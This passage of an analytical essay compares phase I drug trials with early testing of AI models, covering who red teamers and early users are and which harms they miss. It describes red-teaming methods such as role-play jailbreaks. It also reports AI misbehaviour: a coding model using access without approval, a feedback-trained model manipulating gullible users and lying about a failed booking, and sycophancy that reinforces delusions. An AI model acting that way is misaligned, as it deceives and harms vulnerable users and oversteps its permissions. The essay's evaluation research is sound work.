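Even volunteers who are as susceptible as patients can't reveal a harm that requires more exposure than they receive. In the Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474, for example, the exposure that proved dangerous was only slightly greater than what earlier volunteers had taken without trouble.

The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. By the end of 2015, 84 volunteers had taken it with no serious harm. Sixty had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and 24 had taken up to 20 mg a day for ten days. The investigators had used a sentinel only at the lowest single dose, 0.25 mg, according to the developer's account of the trial, *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (Rocha, Santos and colleagues, 2022). They would have staggered later doses if a safety concern had arisen,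 but none did.

On 6 January 2016, six volunteers began taking 50 mg of the drug a day, all at the same time. On the evening of the fifth day, one of them went to hospital in a serious condition. The staff did not at first suspect the drug, and the next morning they gave the other five their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan. The man in hospital died. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016), a clinical report on four of the six, describes bleeding and other damage deep in the brain. One survivor had lasting memory problems, another had lasting damage to balance and coordination, and a third had no symptoms.

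The French medicines agency, ANSM, asked a committee of outside experts to find the cause. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) considered whether the six shared some unusual trait. For example, about 38% of people carry two forms of the FAAH enzyme. The chance that six people picked at random would all do so is 0.38⁶, or about 3 in 1,000, so the committee thought an explanation of this kind very unlikely. The committee blamed the total dose. The volunteers had taken 250 mg by the fifth day, while nobody before them had taken more than 200 mg, over ten days. The experts thought the drug had probably built up in the brain until it damaged something other than its intended target.

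Rocha and colleagues, however, think build-up of the drug is unlikely to have contributed to the harm. In their analysis, the amount in the blood rose in proportion to the dose, and repeated dosing less than doubled it. But their ten-day results only go up to 20 mg a day, because nobody completed ten days at 50 mg. They also measured the drug in blood, whereas the committee suspected that it had accumulated in brain tissue. The mechanism is still uncertain, though both sides link the harm to repeated doses of 50 mg.

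None of the 84 earlier volunteers had taken 50 mg a day for five days, so it would be a mistake to count them as evidence about that dose. With no serious harm among those 84 people, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 3.5%, but five of the six people who took 50 mg a day fell ill within days.

The investigators did not act on a different warning from the earlier volunteers. Animal studies had suggested that blocking the FAAH enzyme completely in humans would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg was almost enough in the volunteers. The committee thought it "absolutely excessive" to plan for doses of up to 100 mg after this result. It also criticised the jump from 20 to 50 mg a day, which was proportionally larger than the earlier increases.

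Similar drugs had also seemed safe. The review *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* notes that hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without such harm. American and European regulators concluded that the cause was specific to BIA 10-2474. A drug can therefore be harmful even when similar drugs have excellent safety records.

Some harm appears only after people stop taking a drug. The developers of pafuramidine, an experimental treatment for sleeping sickness, ran a supporting phase I study in South Africa while they were still following up patients from a phase III trial. They gave 175 volunteers two doses a day for 14 days. According to *Efficacy and Safety of Pafuramidine versus Pentamidine Maleate*, the report on the phase III trial, three of the volunteers developed serious kidney and liver problems after treatment ended.

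The drug's harm had been less clear in patients than in the volunteers. Two patients who took pafuramidine in the phase III trial had developed a kidney disease, but the investigators had not thought the drug a probable cause. They changed their assessment to "possibly related" only after the healthy volunteers fell ill. This supports Karakunnel and colleagues' point about attributing symptoms, since kidney failure is much harder to blame on something else in a person who was well two weeks earlier. It also shows the value of a large group, because if the true rate was 3 in 175, there would have been about a 62% chance of no cases in a trial with 28 volunteers.

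### How often volunteers come to harm

The largest review of harm in phase I trials is the study of 11,028 participants that Bonate and colleagues cite. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel led the study, which *The BMJ* published in 2015. It excludes cancer drugs and covers 394 trials that Pfizer ran at its clinics in Belgium, Singapore and the United States between 2004 and 2011.

Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, reported that 64% of participants had at least one adverse event, most often a headache or drowsiness. Of these events, 85% were mild and 1% were severe. Serious adverse events occurred in 0.31% of participants. The drugs caused 11 of the serious events, study procedures caused seven, and 16 had unrelated causes, including four in people on a placebo. None of the drugs caused a death or a lasting disability.

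Other reviews also found that serious harm is rare. Karakunnel and colleagues cite a 1989 British survey in which 0.04% of more than 8,000 volunteers had a potentially life-threatening reaction over a year. They also cite a review of 475 later studies in which the typical trial had no serious or severe events.

The 11,028 participants in the Pfizer figures were only 4,620 different people. If every participation counted as independent, the rule of three would put the risk of death or lasting disability from the drug below about 1 in 3,700 per trial. Counting each person once raises that limit to about 1 in 1,500. The right limit is probably between the two, since a person who takes a second, different drug provides some new information.

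A low average is also weak evidence about any particular drug. The 394 trials had about 28 participants each, some of them on a placebo. Even if all 28 took the drug and were just as susceptible as patients, there would be about a three in four chance that none of them experienced a harm that affects one person in 100. The pooled figures are good evidence that phase I trials are safe for volunteers, but the trials are too small and too short to show whether the drugs are safe for patients.

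### What later phases add

Drug developers don't expect healthy volunteers to show how patients will respond. In the United States, about 70% of experimental drugs pass phase I, and passing means only that the drug may go on to patients under supervision. In phase II, a small number of patients take it at a dose that might help them. Phase III trials are usually large, and they randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a placebo or another treatment. Phase IV studies continue after approval, when people of all kinds are taking the drug in ordinary conditions.

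Each phase tests the drug on people more like its eventual users, and usually on more of them. Patients in later trials may be older, have other illnesses and take the drug for longer. The risk to them is also easier to justify than it would have been at the start, because tests on healthy volunteers have already shown which doses are intolerable.

Developers sometimes investigate how patients differ before the large trials, using small studies that add one feature of patients at a time. To see how liver disease affects the cancer drug afatinib, researchers gave a single dose to 16 people with mild or moderate liver impairment and to 16 matched healthy people. In other studies, volunteers take a second medicine that speeds up or slows down the enzymes that break down the drug. Researchers also test the effect of meals, and high-fat food increased the absorption of sonidegib fivefold. In all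 these studies, researchers deliberately recruit or create the vulnerable subgroup, as in the earlier example of the 300 vulnerable testers.

Fisher and Walker say that testing before approval is inadequate, and point to the number of drugs that regulators later withdraw or add safety warnings to. They want researchers to justify using healthy, confined volunteers each time, instead of treating it as the normal design. Karakunnel and colleagues are more satisfied with current practice, but they also treat volunteer studies as one part of a longer process.

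AI releases have no fixed equivalent of phases II and III. A trial among a small share of ordinary users comes closest, but developers can skip it, and it may be too brief to reveal slow harms. If a developer goes straight from staff and selected testers to general release, the public is the first representative group to use the model, and any correction comes only after millions of people have been exposed. The make-up of the early group then matters far more than in phase I.

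## Who the early users of frontier models are

Early users can resemble the public in personal traits such as age, health, education and language. They can also resemble the public in what they ask a model for, from computer code to advice about a divorce, or in how they use the answers. Most of the public rely on the answers, while a red team probes for bad ones.

How testers need to resemble the public depends on the harm. If a model gives dangerous answers only in Hindi, testers need to speak Hindi, and their age hardly matters. If an agent tends to delete files it shouldn't, testers need to have given it tasks that involve files. A false answer hurts people who believe it, so testers who doubt all of the model's answers won't reveal that harm, even if they match the public in every other way.

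*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the population that early users would have to resemble. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending about 18 billion messages. More than 70% of the messages had nothing to do with work. Most people wanted practical guidance, information or help with writing. About 4% of messages concerned programming and about 2% concerned relationships and personal reflection, which is still roughly 350 million messages a week. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults whose age was known. The study covers consumer accounts, so it leaves out much of the programming people do through company accounts.

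### Red teams from the crowd

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large red-teaming efforts, for which Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through the online job market Mechanical Turk. They made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to say something harmful.

The group was less varied than its size suggests. About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attempts, some 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Only 115 of the 324 answered a survey about themselves. About two-thirds of those had a college degree, compared with a third of Americans. None was under 25, two were 65 or older, and 106 reported no disability. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether the 50 busiest workers were among the 115.

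Pay also affected what the workers tried. Anthropic paid by the task, and some workers finished faster by using templates that asked for an insulting word for one group after another. The researchers found no attacks that involved writing code, although the models' training data included Python programs. Anthropic's own staff successfully attacked the model by asking it to play a malevolent character, an approach missing from the crowd's data. Some workers asked how to make bombs or drugs, but the researchers did not know whether those workers could tell a correct recipe from a wrong one.

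Two years later, Google DeepMind tried a more controlled design. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave each of 225 red teamers a randomly generated assignment that specified which rule to get the chatbot to break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, in some cases, which demographic group to target. Their participants were more mixed than Anthropic's in some respects. Of the 313 people who attacked the model or rated its answers, 24% were Black and a third reported anxiety. But all lived in the United States, only 1% were 65 or older, and the attacks were only in English.

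Weidinger and colleagues also compared red teams' conversations with real ones. They took up to 4,000 conversations each from their own study, from Anthropic's, and from a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. They added conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable, and sorted them all into 20 groups by subject. Five of the groups show how far apart the sources were:

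| Subject | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Software and image analysis | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.8% | 3% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Gender and race bias | 2% | 4% | 1% | 25% |

Advice was the most common subject of the conversations users complained about, but red teams hardly tested it. Part of the gap comes from the design of the tests. DeepMind's red teamers were following instructions when they attacked race and gender stereotypes, and unlike many real users, they could not upload files. Complaints are also an imperfect guide to harm, since users flag only what they notice and some were merely annoyed by a refusal. Even so, none of the three red-teaming efforts overlapped entirely with the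 conversations users complained about. The open-ended instructions at Anthropic and DEF CON did not help, because the attackers still concentrated on a few kinds of misuse.

### Red teaming as a job

Employees and contractors now do much of the red teaming. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it. Their average age was 26, two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. They worked at technology companies, specialist contractors, universities and government projects, on products including a shopping platform, a therapy app and an educational system for schoolchildren.

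Few of the red teamers interviewed drew on research about users. When asked whom they were trying to protect, they gave vague answers: teenagers, people who easily believe others, or customers of the company's shopping platform. One said he tried to imagine the user's perspective. Another said his company recruited "high-quality users" for its red team, meaning real users who were better at disruption than most.

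Organisations often use specialists to represent the public. At the company building the therapy app, psychologists helped guide the model's training. The questionnaires they used were sound, but many users were confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, so the company had to shorten them. The psychologists knew about patients in therapy, but that didn't mean they knew how people behave with a chatbot.

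Working close to developers also narrowed what red teamers looked for. One interviewee said that red teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults suggested by the training method. Another worked from a list of four to five thousand forbidden terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would produce them. The study shows that professional red teamers can have a narrow view of the public, but it can't show how common these habits are, because it covered only 17 people, some of whom recruited others they knew. Most of the interviewees were also not testing the most advanced models.

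### What developers disclose about outside testers

Developers of frontier models usually describe their outside testers in system cards or technical reports. The details they give have changed over time:

| Model | Outside testers | What the developer says about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100 people | From 29 countries, speaking 45 languages |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | "A small set" of groups | Experts on autonomous systems, societal risks, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
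| GPT-5 (2025) | More than 400 people | Included 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Four private firms for jailbreaks, plus specialist organisations | Firms with long experience of testing OpenAI's models |

For GPT-4o, OpenAI listed the testers' countries and languages, which are at least some of the facts needed to judge how closely the testers resembled later users. For GPT-5, it put more emphasis on the testers' effort and expertise. It reported that outside testers worked more than 5,000 hours, or about 12 hours each, but its account of the campaigns didn't break the testers down by country, language or age.

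OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the four firms without naming them or giving the number of testers, their countries or their languages. It emphasises the firms' long relationships with OpenAI, which have let them learn its policies and refine their attacks over several launches. This experience makes them better attackers but less like newcomers to chatbots, much as repeat volunteers in drug trials differ from first-timers. OpenAI names some specialist testers, including SecureBio for biological risks and Irregular for cyberattacks.

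According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google concentrates outside testing on its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability. Outside groups had access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks and devised their own tests independently of Google DeepMind. At the time of the report, Google had not carried out outside safety tests on the Flash models, which are faster and cheaper. This is a reasonable use of limited expert time if danger rises with capability, but a cheaper model may have more users, and more inexperienced ones.

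In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, OpenAI staff Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write that the ideal team may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. In practice, OpenAI starts with the risks it wants to study and chooses people to match. For GPT-4 it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to misinformation and bias. Internal teams usually choose the initial risks, and outside experts may then add others.

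No common rule requires developers to publish any of this. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises and found no standard for reporting them. Only three had led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found. The researchers proposed that organisers record how diverse a team is, what its members know, why they were chosen and what blind spots they may have. Without such records, outsiders don't know which subgroups the testers belonged to, so they can't reweight the testers to match the public.

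### A search for the worst case

Red team members try to find the worst thing a model can do, so their results don't show how often the public will come to harm, which depends on what people ordinarily ask. This would be true even if the team matched the public perfectly in age, language and education.

The subgroup formula shows the difference if *s* is a kind of conversation's share of all conversations and *r* is how often that kind does harm. The overall rate of harm is again the sum of *s* × *r*. A red team looks for conversations with a high *r* and pays little attention to *s*. If it finds a jailbreak that works 90% of the time but is used in only one conversation in ten million, the jailbreak adds about 0.09 harmful conversations per million. If advice makes up 30% of conversations and harms one in 100,000 people who ask for it, it adds three per million, more than 30 times as many.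 The red team would report the jailbreak but probably never encounter the harmful advice.

The red team's priorities may still be right. If the jailbreak helps someone make a biological weapon, one success could be worse than all the cases of bad advice combined, so the developer needs to know that the jailbreak exists. Ahmad and colleagues don't include estimating how often ordinary users will be harmed among the purposes of outside red teaming. They list four: discovering new risks, stress-testing safeguards, adding specialist knowledge and providing an independent assessment.

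Red teaming is closer to a deliberate overdose study than to a sentinel cohort. Researchers who give far more than the normal dose learn which organ fails first and how wide the safety margin is. If nothing goes wrong, they have good evidence that a normal dose isn't poisonous, but they have learned little about rare allergies, which depend more on the patient than on the dose.

In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the four firms could see when each layer of the safeguards blocked them, which ordinary users cannot. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This is better evidence that the model resists misuse than the same result from casual users, who would have attacked with less skill and less information. It is weak evidence about harms that need no attack, such as when a user asks an innocent question and gets flattering, mistaken advice.

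It is equally hard to estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong from the share of attacks that succeed. The success rate depends on how hard attackers try, and raters may disagree about what counts as success. In the 2022 Anthropic study by Ganguli and colleagues, attackers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, but when three reviewers rated a sample of the attempts, their agreement was only poor to fair.

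Red teams can give more useful numbers when they compare two models. The 25 security specialists who tested whether GPT-5 would help plan violent attacks compared its answers with those of an older model, o3, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time. Because the same people attacked both models in the same way, the comparison is informative even though they were nothing like the public. It shows which model better resists their attacks, but not how often either would do harm.

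A red team can also be asked to behave more like ordinary users. Some assignments in the DeepMind study called for little hostility and an everyday purpose, such as looking something up. But the testers still knew they were looking for rule violations, and unlike a worried patient asking the same questions, they had no reason to act on the answers.

### Staff who rely on the model

Employees are more like the public in this respect, because they use a new model for their own work. They may leave it running on a long task and accept the result. This ordinary use can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for.

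Their work is much less typical. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its use on more than 54,000 coding tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A monitor then read the model's reasoning and flagged signs of misbehaviour. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still sometimes used special access without clear approval, or gave an automated process broader permissions than the process needed.

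OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about risk inside the company and warns that they do not directly measure safety outside it, because internal and external use differ. Programming made up about 4% of messages in the 2025 study of ChatGPT, so even a very large sample of employees' coding tasks gives little information about most of what the public asks.

Staff are more like customers who use the same coding agent, because their tasks are similar, but the two groups may still differ in skill. A professional programmer can read the agent's code, spot an unnecessary permission and remove it. A shop owner who asks the same agent to build a website may not know that permissions exist, and so may miss the mistake.

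Staff also differ from the public demographically. They are adults, for example, while some of ChatGPT's users are children. OpenAI uses difficult examples based on real use to test how Astra treats under-18s, so employees do not have to stand in for them. The tests cover six known areas of concern, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, but they can't show what else a teenager might do with the model.

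### Whom selection favours

Trusted testers are more varied than staff, but developers usually choose them for reasons that have little to do with how closely they resemble later users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses of the model before its release. These partners presumably used it more like paying customers than a red team would have. But a business partner can tell a developer more about business use than about personal use, such as someone asking for comfort late at night.

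Security releases are more selective still. Anthropic itself chose its partners for Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Organisations can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme for GPT-6 Astra on behalf of their teams, and individuals can apply if they verify their identity. Individuals must also turn on stronger account security to use its more permissive version, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also restricts access for high-risk organisations and in high-risk places.

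These rules suit a programme for defenders, but screening for trustworthiness excludes the people most likely to misuse the model, and focusing on qualified security workers excludes those least able to handle it. The remaining users are unusually honest and skilled, so few problems among them is weak evidence that the general public would have few.

Trusted testers also get a stronger version of Astra that is, in effect, a different product. On one set of tests, Astra with its ordinary safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write code showing that a software flaw could be exploited, while Daybreak Blue completed 92%. Trusted testers can therefore reveal dangers that the public version would mostly block, but they can't show how well the ordinary safeguards work or how often they frustrate honest users.

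### Expertise as an answer to the problem

Developers could reply, with some support from the evidence, that testers don't need to resemble the public as long as together they know enough to find whatever might go wrong. A biologist could tell whether a model's laboratory protocol would work and a random member of the public could not, which is why OpenAI asked scientists to test its o1 models on experimental procedures. A representative group of a few thousand people would also probably miss a rare harm that one specialist could produce on purpose.

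Experts can find problems they are not prone to. Microsoft used more than 70 of its own security and safety specialists, along with almost a million automated conversations, to test GPT-5 for 18 kinds of harm. The team reported that the model could do better at recognising and responding to some people in mental or emotional distress, as OpenAI had found with earlier models. The testers did not have to be in distress to discover this, but someone had to include emotional harm in the tests.

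The DeepMind study allows a more direct test, because it assigned half of the attacks on each demographic group to members of that group and half to outsiders. Belonging to the group made no clear difference to how often people got the chatbot to break the rule. Members succeeded 26% of the time and outsiders 29%, a gap that could easily be chance.

When Weidinger and colleagues asked people to rate conversations for hate speech, members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule against it in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to accept a disclaimer from the chatbot as sufficient. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly for stereotypes as a separate category.

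Weidinger and colleagues count lived experience as a kind of expertise, alongside medical training and fact-checking. This removes some of the conflict between choosing testers for their expertise and choosing them because they resemble the wider population. A red team doesn't need to include every age, country and income group, since many of those traits may have no bearing on a particular harm. But if the people most likely to be hurt notice things that others overlook, some of them belong on the team because of what they know.

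The skill of the invited experts is no reason to think that the list of experts is complete. Developers invite virologists because they already worry about viruses. The four firms that attacked Astra were all looking for jailbreaks, so a fifth would have added more skill than variety. The advantage of representative users is that they bring their own purposes to the model, including some that nobody at the company had thought to list.

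## Harms that expert early users rarely meet

A person's susceptibility to harm from a chatbot depends more on their knowledge, state of mind, age and language than on the physical traits, such as liver function and genes, that affect susceptibility to a drug. The staff and red teams who use a model first differ from much of the public in most of these respects. For example, a user who knows less about a problem than they do is more likely to leave out an important fact, believe a bad answer and act on it.

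### Medical questions from people without medical training

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised study by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Language models tested alone identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

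The models had the same medical knowledge in both tests, so the trouble must have arisen in the conversation. People may have left out symptoms, described them misleadingly or failed to recognise the right answer among several suggestions. A doctor on a red team who types in a complete case would see the model fail in about one case in 20, while the public ended up with the wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The participants were working through scenarios, though, so they had less reason to read the replies carefully than someone in pain would have. Failing to name a condition also does no harm if the person goes to the right place for treatment anyway.

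People with some medical training seem to get much more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning* reports a randomised trial in rheumatology in which 34 medical students worked with a language model and 34 worked without one. Those with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, of a disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. The trial used different cases from Bean and colleagues and had no untrained participants, so its success rates are only loosely comparable with theirs. But the students probably knew which findings mattered and could choose sensibly among the model's suggestions.

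Hua and colleagues also wrote four medical cases in which a patient opens with a vague, harmless-sounding message and reveals the danger later. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", but turns out to have diabetes, to have skipped insulin and to be breathing abnormally. Together, these signs suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

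In July 2026 the researchers gave these cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the first replies to the vomiting patient included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. When a patient wrote "chest hurt", all three models' replies began with a list of emergency signs and included questions. The models were more cautious when the message sounded alarming, but a patient who doesn't know that a symptom is alarming won't describe it that way.

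A short instruction to ask questions first removed the premature advice in all 12 cases, although only one of the three models then asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The demonstration was small, with four scripts, each run once per model under each condition. Even without the instruction, the models corrected 8 of the 9 unsafe plans that patients mentioned, such as going to sleep. The danger is greatest for a patient who reads the advice about toast and bananas and closes the chat without mentioning their diabetes.

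Some medical failures occur even when the user is well informed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. In 52% of emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, though it recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions. Clinicians had described the symptoms properly, so expert testers could have found these errors.

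In borderline cases from the same test, the odds that the tool would change its recommendation were about 12 times as high when the case included family or friends who played down the symptoms. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). A worried patient might well mention that her husband says it's just indigestion, but a doctor testing the tool might never think to add that.

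Models handle such gaps differently. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test in which researchers cut off the second half of the user's last message. GPT-5.5 answered one of these fragments with a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression, without saying that important information might be missing. Claude Opus had no substantive failure of this kind in a run of 50 items. Developers can also train a model to ask for missing information, and users seem to like the result. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that participants in a 130-person comparison found a context-seeking model more helpful than the model it was based on.

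The doctors on Hua's team found the problem by imitating untrained patients. This supports the case for expert testers, as long as at least one of them thinks to write like someone who doesn't know what is wrong.

### Models that treat some users differently

Testers who imitate an ordinary user's question can still miss a harm if the model's answer depends on who seems to be asking. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training could produce such a model.

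Chatbot users can often rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a developer can train the model to get more approval. Williams and colleagues simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the results.

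In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, theft or violence. Most approved of sound advice. A minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in to the temptation. Each user came with a short description, and the descriptions of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the therapist.

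Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to identify these users from other cues when it was not told they were gullible.

For this kind of fault, the composition of a test group matters far more than its size. In the earlier worked example, even 3,000 representative testers would probably have missed the problem, because each vulnerable person had only a 1% chance of harm. Suppose instead that a model gives harmful encouragement to everyone in the vulnerable 2%. A representative group of 100 people would then have an 87% chance of including someone who receives it (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), but 3,000 independent-minded professionals would never receive it, however long they used the model.

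Standard tests did no better than such a group. After training with users of whom 2% were gameable, the model scored no differently from the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place. Using another model to filter out bad training examples had mixed results. In a booking task, for instance, the filter stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

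The experiment is two years old, the models were small, and simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones. Better evidence about whether real users reward harmful behaviour has appeared since then. OpenAI acknowledged a sycophancy problem in GPT-4o in April 2025. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had chosen to rate. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could seriously distort their beliefs, values or decisions. People who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it also rated their conversations above average, while those who had sent a message or taken some other action they regretted rated theirs well below average.

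The incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated therefore exists in real ratings. Whether it affects a public model depends on how the developer uses those ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They found that selecting replies by its scores did little to increase harmful replies, which is somewhat reassuring, but also did little to reduce them. Neither study found a released model that had learned to single out vulnerable users. If a model did learn this from the public's ratings after release, its earlier testers would have used a version that did not yet have the fault.

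### Conversations that weaken people's judgement

Sharma and colleagues measured how often conversations with Claude could leave people "disempowered", which they define as having less accurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's own values. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work.

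Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these, Claude might confirm a user's belief that intelligence agencies were following them, or that they were a prophet. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions, such as repeatedly sending a partner messages that Claude wrote. Milder forms were much more common, and each type appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Users usually led these exchanges by asking whether they were right or what they should do, and Claude gave them the answer they wanted.

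Testers' conversations differ from the public's, so even a large test may include few with severe potential for distorted beliefs. If the conversations were alike, 3,000 testers having 100 each would produce about 230 of these, at the rate of 1 in 1,300. But the risk varies by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

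Part of this gap comes from the subject of the conversation, so a programmer who asked Claude about a divorce might also be at risk. But the user's condition also seems to matter. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and conversations had potential for disempowerment more often when the user appeared more vulnerable. The patterns were similar for emotional attachment to Claude and dependence on it. The same model rated both the user's condition and the risk from the same transcripts, so some of the association may come from how it rates distressed conversations.

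The study counts conversations, so it can't show how many people are affected or whether a few heavy users account for most of the cases. It also mainly measures the potential for harm. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted inconsistently with their own values appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are too low, because people who later regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

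Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models changed, different people gave ratings, or users became more willing to confide in Claude. If the users or their habits are changing, a group of early users that matched the public a year ago may no longer do so.

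### Psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates per person rather than per conversation. It estimates what share of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of three kinds of serious trouble. The next table applies these rates to 3,000 testers who resemble the public and to a billion users. A billion is slightly more than ChatGPT's audience, which OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put at more than 900 million people a week.

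| Possible signs in a given week | Share of users | Expected among 3,000 testers | Expected among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 2 | 700,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 4 or 5 | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 4 or 5 | 1.5 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't simply be added up.

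If the testers were as likely as the public to show signs of psychosis or mania, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 3,000 did so in a given week. If they were only a tenth as likely, the chance would be 81%. Not everyone who shows these signs is harmed by the model. Suppose its replies seriously hurt one in 100 of those who do. Among a billion users, this would be 7,000 people a week. Among 3,000 representative testers, the chance of at least one case in a week would be about 2%.

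The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI warns that they may change substantially as its methods improve. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than true cases. If a detector wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, false alarms would come to 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania. The detector would also miss people who never mention their symptoms. Even clinicians who rated the model's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

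OpenAI's tests of its models' replies are better evidence that early users had missed something. The company updated GPT-5 in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians, then compared it with the August version. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, automated graders found that the older version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of cases and the new one in 92%. The figure rose from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance, and from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had chosen conversations in which models were likely to fail, so these figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users received a bad reply.

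Microsoft's red team had noticed a weakness of this kind before GPT-5's release. But OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models only with this update. The older version did best on suicide and self-harm, which the standard tests already covered. This suggests that the testers' skill mattered less than whether the standard tests included the problem.

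In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose notes recorded psychotic symptoms that had worsened with chatbot use. At that rate, even a group of 3,000 psychiatric patients would probably contain no documented case.

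Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned only a neutral use of AI, such as looking up recipes. A developer who wanted to include the most vulnerable people in a test could therefore not rely on recruiting those with a known psychotic disorder, because many of the people at risk have not yet been diagnosed.

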